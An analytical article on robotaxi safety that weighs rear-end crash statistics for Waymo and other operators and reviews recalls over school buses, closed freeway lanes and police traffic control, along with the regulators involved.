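The worry that other drivers hit cautious automated cars more often goes back to the first crash reports that California required from companies testing these cars. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied 12 of these accidents and found the automated car at fault in only one. Based on the brief reports, they thought the other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently in most of the rest.

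By March 2017, there were 26 accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California, most of them from Google's project, which had just become Waymo. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that 62% were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% of crashes between ordinary cars. In most of these collisions, another vehicle hit a test car that was stopped or nearly stopped. Favarò and colleagues warned against concluding that automated cars were twice as likely to be in a rear-end crash. They thought the cars were avoiding other kinds of crash, which made rear-end collisions a larger share of the total. This explanation was plausible, but the share alone couldn't confirm it.

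Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, directly measured how often automated vehicles were hit from behind, using reports up to March 2020. For human drivers, he used recordings from a study that put cameras in more than 3,500 volunteers' cars. The cameras caught light bumps that nobody reported to the police, so both sets of figures include minor contacts.

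| Cars | Times another vehicle hit them from behind, per million miles |
|---|---|
| Automated test cars, all companies | 17.2 |
| Cruise, mostly in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 |
| Human-driven cars, all roads | 3.6 |
| Human-driven cars, business and industrial districts | 7.6 |

Across all roads, other vehicles hit the test cars nearly five times as often as they hit human-driven cars. But the companies tested mostly in busy places, where human-driven cars also get hit more often. Waymo's rate of being hit was 37% above the rate for human-driven cars in business districts, a difference that could be due to chance.

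Goodall also separated stopped cars from moving ones. Other vehicles hit moving test cars 8.4 times per million miles, compared with 6.5 for human-driven cars in business districts. They hit stopped test cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for the human-driven cars. He concluded that if the test cars' behaviour contributed to these crashes, the cause was probably where and when they stopped, not how hard they braked. That doesn't quite follow, because a car that brakes hard and stops half a second before the impact also counts as stopped.

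Waymo's account of its early crashes suggests that many of the stops before rear-end collisions were ordinary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes 14 real rear-end collisions and two simulated ones, and the other vehicle hit the Waymo in all but one of the 16. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or traffic ahead, which a driver behind should expect.

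### Share and rate

In an IIHS study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos less often than they would have rear-ended human drivers over the same distance, although these hits made up a larger share of the Waymos' crashes. Another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo in 13 of its 64 police-reportable crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% for human drivers. But human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the 50 million miles that the Waymos drove. About 22 of those would have been rear-end hits, so the Waymos had about 40% fewer.

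Every two-car rear-end crash between human drivers has one striking vehicle and one that is struck, so human drivers are in each position equally often. Teoh and colleagues report that this balance does not hold for Waymos.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo was struck | Waymo was striking |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | 13 | 2 |
| Expected of human drivers over the same distance | 22 | 22 |
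| Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 40% lower | 91% lower |
| Range allowing for chance | 65% lower to 3% higher | 98% lower to 63% lower |

Waymos clearly run into other cars less often than human drivers do. The evidence that other drivers hit Waymos less often than they hit human-driven cars is weaker, because the uncertainty range barely includes no difference.

Newer figures suggest that the true reduction is smaller than 40%. By June 2026, Waymo had been in 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. That is the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash on its safety hub. Waymo doesn't separate crashes in which its car was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle, but a rough estimate is possible. The 169 human crashes should divide about evenly, with about 85 of each kind. If Waymos were struck in 13 out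 of every 15 cases, as in the IIHS study, other drivers ran into them in about 76 of the 88 crashes, about 10% below the human figure.

The result is much the same for crashes that set off an airbag. Waymos were in 34 such front-to-rear crashes, compared with 57 expected. By the same split, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in about 29 of them, compared with between 28 and 29 for human drivers.

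Neither estimate is exact. The human injury figure includes Waymo's correction for crashes that people don't report. Without it, the human figure would fall from 85 to about 57, and other drivers would have hit Waymos about a third more often than human-driven cars. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which lowers its injury count. The airbag comparison avoids both problems, so it is the better guide, and it shows no difference. Waymo has therefore halved its rear-end crashes mostly by not running into other vehicles, while the rate at which other drivers run into its cars may hardly have changed.

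### Counting strikers without counting miles

Waymo publishes its mileage, but most robotaxi companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. It covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, including 576 with no driver in the car.

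In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. That is a ratio of 0.121 (plausible range 0.05 to 0.23), compared with one to one for human drivers. Without the company that filed most of the reports, the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.45.

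The method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a car is hit as a substitute for the miles it drives. It assumes that any car on the road runs the same risk of somebody hitting it from behind, so that a car hit twice as often must have driven about twice as far. In terms of rates:

Jang's ratio = striking rate relative to human drivers ÷ struck rate relative to human drivers

If other drivers hit automated cars as often per mile as human-driven ones, the denominator of this fraction is one, and the ratio shows how often the automated cars hit others. With the IIHS figures for Waymo, the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's result. Both studies use the same federal reports, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

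The assumption would fail if Waymos braked so abruptly that other drivers ran into them 1.8 times as often as into human-driven cars. If Waymos still ran into others as rarely as before, the ratio would fall from 0.09 to 0.05 (0.09 ÷ 1.8). Waymos would then look better at avoiding collisions only because other drivers were hitting them more often.

Jang checked for this problem by comparing how often the cars were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary 52% of the time and human-driven cars 65%, so Jang found no sign that driving style was distorting the ratio. But this check can't detect abrupt braking, because a driver may hit a car that is still slowing down. The larger share of automated cars moving at impact could be due to abrupt braking or to chance.

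In other types of crash, the automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones.

| Type of crash | Automated car stationary at impact | Human-driven car stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, both vehicles heading the same way | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the path of another | 42% | 5% |
| Both go straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |

A Waymo that stops for a car crossing its path may still get hit, but usually less hard than if it had kept going. A Waymo that stops in a lane to wait behind a van is in the way of drivers squeezing past. Jang's figures don't separate these cases. They also probably come from small samples, since 65% and 42% would match 11 of 17 crashes and 5 of 12.

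The companies also write the crash reports. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash from the company's written account. In 26 crashes, the form's coded fields showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven because it tended to adopt the company's framing. Jang therefore relied on the coded fields for this. Companies fill in those fields too, but recording which part of the car made contact leaves less room for interpretation than describing what happened.

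Towing could also have distorted the results. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even after a light bump that damaged only a sensor. Across the full set of reports, the automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. Counting every crash with a tow as serious would therefore include many minor hits on robotaxis. Jang recalculated the ratio with stricter definitions, and it stayed between 0.077 and 0.150.

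### Why people run into Waymos

Robotaxi crashes are reported more completely than human drivers' crashes, which explains some of the alarming totals. Of the 736 robotaxi crashes that IIHS researchers examined, 262 were front-to-rear, but they counted only 53 of those as police-reportable. Comparing all 262 with police records of human crashes would make robotaxis look about five times worse than comparing only the 53. This difference in reporting can't explain Goodall's results, since his human data also included minor bumps.

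How often cars are hit from behind also depends on the type of street. In Goodall's data, other vehicles hit human-driven cars from behind 0.6 times per million miles in moderately built-up residential areas and 7.6 times in business districts. Robotaxis go where passengers are, so a regional average probably understates how often human-driven cars are hit on the same streets. On slow streets, though, fewer hits do enough damage for anyone to call the police.

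Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and classed 48 as hits from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Hits from behind |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Waiting in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

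A Waymo's caution can hardly be to blame when it is hit at a red light, where everybody has to stop. At a stop sign, the driver behind might have expected it to roll through. The review counts crashes at signs and lights together, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 could have happened that way. Two of the 78 crashes may have followed needless stops. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, it started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why.

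Needless or badly placed stops seem to cause only a minority of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or might have been, the main contributor in seven of the 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes. The robotaxi was the striking vehicle in only three, so in at least four cases they thought it might have been mainly responsible for being hit from behind. These figures cover every company, including Cruise.

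Rear-end crashes aren't always minor. In September 2025, a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, fell in front of another car, and later died in hospital. Understanding AI counted this crash as one of six in which a Waymo was yielding.

The studies of following distance suggest that people may also follow Waymos more closely than other cars. The table compares the possible effect of this with the effect of the Waymo's own braking. Both cars are travelling at 40 km/h when the Waymo starts to brake to a stop. The driver behind eventually brakes as hard as possible, slowing by 9 metres per second every second. Each figure is the longest that driver can take to respond without hitting the Waymo.

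| How quickly the Waymo slows | Driver following at 1.4 s | Driver following at 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gently, by 2 m/s every second | 3.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Firmly, by 4 m/s every second | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |
| As hard as possible, by 9 m/s every second | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |

A driver who follows a Waymo 0.4 seconds closer has 0.4 to 0.6 seconds less time to respond. If the Waymo brakes firmly instead of gently, the driver behind has over a second less. Gentle braking could therefore more than make up for a driver following too closely.

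### What would settle it

To find out why people run into Waymos, researchers need to know how closely the driver behind was following and how hard the Waymo braked in the seconds before each collision. Published reports often don't make clear even how hard the Waymo braked. In December 2025, for example, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes for a dog in a Phoenix street, but Understanding AI could say only that the Waymo may have braked suddenly.

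Researchers would need the same measurements from stops that ended safely. If the Waymo had braked hard in 20% of the collisions but in only 2% of all its stops, a hard stop would be about 12 times as likely as any other stop to end with somebody hitting the car. Researchers would also have to separate hard stops that prevented something worse, such as hitting a child, from unnecessary ones.

Waymo's sensors also record how closely nearby human drivers follow one another and how they brake at the same junctions, which would provide a comparison. If most people who hit Waymos were following closely during gentle, ordinary stops, Waymo could do little beyond braking even earlier. But it could prevent many of the hits by changing its software if most of them happen when a Waymo brakes hard or stops for no clear reason.

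## Do the cars drive predictably in unusual situations?

Waymos mostly drive predictably on routine trips, but they have made repeated mistakes around school buses, closed lanes and police officers directing traffic. Their low crash rate doesn't measure how well they handle these situations, because nearly all of their miles are routine and a car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

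Neighbours are also least prepared for these mistakes. Suppose people expect a human driver to pass a stopped school bus one time in five and a Waymo to do so one time in 1,000. On the measure of surprise that Waymo's researchers proposed, a human who passes the bus scores ln(80 ÷ 20), or 1.4, and a Waymo that does so scores ln(99.9 ÷ 0.1), or 6.9. Waymos would cause far less surprise on average, but a parent who trusts them might let a child step out sooner in front of one.

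### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and the stop sign on its side extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo stop for such a bus and then drive around it. According to NHTSA, the car turned across the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before.

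In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users meant to do. The cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly judged that it was in the way and drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo reported that the older software had not behaved this way. People who had watched Waymos wait properly for school buses that spring could therefore no longer rely on them to do so by late September.

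Waymo's first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September, and it had corrected every car by 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. After its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo decided on 2 December to file a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

Austin's school district had by then documented 19 cases of Waymos passing its buses. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to a district letter that Government Technology quoted. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during the hours when the district wanted the cars off the road.

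The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, reconstructed one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a staff member in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

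The recall's software fix was meant to keep a car waiting at a school bus even if the software judged that the car was in the way. It wasn't designed for this case, in which the car drove off because a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's cars can reject such advice, but this one accepted it. The driver behind may have taken the Waymo's move as a sign that it was safe to go. Five of the six drivers who passed the bus were human, so the Waymo did no worse than the people around it, though that is a low standard.

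On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to check whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had found happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix may still have helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks and the period after the fix was much longer. For example, if there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 over the next 20 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. But a fix that fully worked would have brought the rate close to zero.

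Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have helped. But citations undercount violations, because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either didn't recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

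Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 in a Waymo that month when it reached a construction zone. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Then it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and an officer shouted at it to stop. This fits Waymo's explanation, because software that treated the fast traffic alongside as the greater danger could have steered the car towards the empty lane. Workers in that lane would have had no reason to expect a car to come through the cones and accelerate.

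Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 of them. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the software by 29 June.

Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software so the cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

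Accounts disagree on the date of that last incident, which determines whether the update had already failed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, the day before the update. The recall papers, as Rivers reports them, give 9 November, three days after it. The later date is more likely because it comes from Waymo's own filing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. It judged Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones, a spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He said the cars did this after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed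 the problem.

Waymo then also suspended freeway trips in its other cities, though the order covered only California. The company stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 cars for driving in closed lanes but had no software fix ready.

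In these accounts, at least 24 cars entered closed lanes or construction zones in 2026, 15 of them on just three days. Waymos share their software, so a layout that confuses one car may confuse every Waymo that reaches it, and a road crew that has just had one drive through its cones may see another.

### Police directing traffic

On 10 November, a day after the Highway 101 incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo passed other traffic, came close to the patrol car and at one point signalled to go around it, according to Maxwell. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

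No ordinary sign tells drivers what to do in a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the officer, who was swerving with lights on and obviously didn't want to be passed. Going around a slow vehicle is normally good assertive driving, but here the officer was using the slow vehicle to tell everyone to stay back, and the other drivers understood that.

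The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November also covers all 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction, and then something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The defect was that the cars didn't always stay stopped when this happened. If a bus passes between a human driver and an officer with a raised hand, the driver knows the officer is still there and keeps waiting. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

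### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

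Unlike the cars that passed school buses, this one seems to have reacted well once it detected the danger. Waymo said it braked hard from about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) to under 6 (10 km/h) before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour (23 km/h). Even if that is right, the car might have been going too fast for a street where children could be hidden from view.

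A small reduction in speed would have made a large difference. A car that brakes equally hard over the same distance loses the same amount of speed squared:

impact speed² = starting speed² − (17² − 6²) = starting speed² − 253

A car that started braking at the same spot from 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) would have stopped before reaching the child, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. Whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly depends on what the street looked like in the seconds before. Many parents would slow down if they saw a crossing guard and double-parked cars at school time, because they'd expect a child to appear.

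### Cruise and other operators

The worst mistake by a robotaxi in San Francisco involved a Cruise car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on Market Street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car drove on towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour (11 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

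A human driver would very likely have stayed stopped after hitting a person. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what they could do. It also said the video Cruise first showed it ended at the initial stop, before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

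Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a milder version of the same fault. In May 2025, one of its empty cars braked at a San Francisco junction, and a person on an electric scooter hit it and fell beside it. The car then started moving again and completed its turn. It didn't touch the rider a second time, but Zoox recalled 270 vehicles so that they would stay still when someone vulnerable might be next to them.

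The Cruise and Zoox cars both stopped after the collision and then moved when they should have waited. Waymos did the same in front of school buses and at the junction with the hidden officer. Companies need rules that get a stopped car moving again, because otherwise cars would be stranded in the street, as happened in San Francisco's power cut. These rules are dangerous when the software has misjudged why the car stopped. A more assertive driving style may also make cars quicker to resume, but in its filing Waymo attributes the school-bus fault to a change in prediction, not to an attempt to make the cars bolder.

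A Tesla robotaxi made a different kind of mistake in June 2025, during the first days of the company's service in Austin. A passenger filmed it starting a left turn, abandoning the turn and driving along a lane meant for oncoming traffic, though no one was coming. The case is only loosely comparable with Waymo's, because a Tesla employee was supervising from the passenger seat.

### Who can act

No single agency oversees robotaxis in California.

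| Body | What it can do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Grant, restrict or suspend permits for driverless cars | Suspended Cruise in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 |
| CPUC | License companies to carry passengers and charge them | Approved Waymo's paid driverless rides in 2023 and fined Cruise $112,500 in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Investigate safety defects, order recalls and fine companies that don't report properly | Fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 and is investigating Waymo over school buses and the Santa Monica crash |
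| NTSB | Investigate and recommend changes, but not enforce them | Is investigating Waymo's school-bus incidents and the Santa Monica crash |
| Police | Report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer | Gained this power in California in July 2026 |

NHTSA covers the whole country, but it doesn't approve each software release before the cars use it. It usually acts after something has gone wrong, and a company can file a recall before the agency orders one. California's DMV can act faster, as it did within days of the November incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit but left the city service running. San Francisco can neither grant nor withdraw these permits.

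California's new rules closed the gap that had kept the San Bruno police from ticketing an illegal U-turn. An officer who sees a driverless car run a red light or fail to yield to a pedestrian can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to Maxwell, the company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review because the car put someone in danger. The DMV can then limit the company's fleet size, service area, speeds or operating conditions. Those limits would hurt a company of Waymo's size far more than a traffic fine. The notices also record bad driving that didn't end in a crash, but only when an officer sees it.

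### Do the fixes hold?

The table lists Waymo's recalls since December 2025. Each covers thousands of cars because they all run the faulty software, so the size of a recall doesn't show how many cars drove incorrectly.

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Waymo's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove off while a school bus was still showing its stop signals | New software by 17 November 2025 | Further incidents and a federal query |
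| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Kept cars away from roads and weather with a high flood risk | Final fix still in development when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software by 29 June | At least 11 more entries into closed lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped all freeway trips | No software fix yet |
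| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | New software by 6 November | Too early to judge |

The favourable interpretation is that these errors are rare and that Waymo corrects each one across its whole fleet. In November 2025 it updated all its cars in twelve days, weeks before it filed the recall. It had also corrected an earlier fault before filing a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars for collisions with gates and chains covered only software older than a release from the previous November. No company can update human drivers this way, and people who pass school buses or speed through roadworks often go on doing it for years.

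The less favourable interpretation is that the fixes don't work reliably. Cars kept passing school buses after the December recall and entering closed lanes after the June recall, and three did so again after the update on 6 November. Each time, Waymo had decided its cars were fit to keep driving.

So far, the record supports the less favourable view for school buses and closed lanes. Waymo seems able to correct a specific cause of error, but a situation such as a stopped school bus can go wrong for several reasons. The software that Waymo installed in November 2025 was meant to stop cars from driving off to get out of a bus's way, but it did not address the case in which a remote worker misidentified a bus. On freeways, the cars missed some closures because they didn't act on a ramp sign and others because they prioritized a different hazard, so correcting one cause left others in place.

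Restrictions on where the cars drive have been more dependable. A Waymo that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and one that avoids flood-prone roads in heavy rain is unlikely to drive into deep water. But restrictions don't make the software better at handling these situations, and Waymo can't ban its cars from every street that school buses use without giving up much of its service.

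Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars meet these situations, so it's unclear how rare the errors are. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a poor record if its cars had met 1,000 closures that autumn and a good one if they had met 100,000. NHTSA could ask for those counts as part of its query.

The number of errors will also grow with the fleet unless the cars get better. Waymo's target of 20,000 cars is about four and a half times its present fleet. If each car drove as much as today, Waymo would have to cut the rate of these errors by 78% to keep their number the same.
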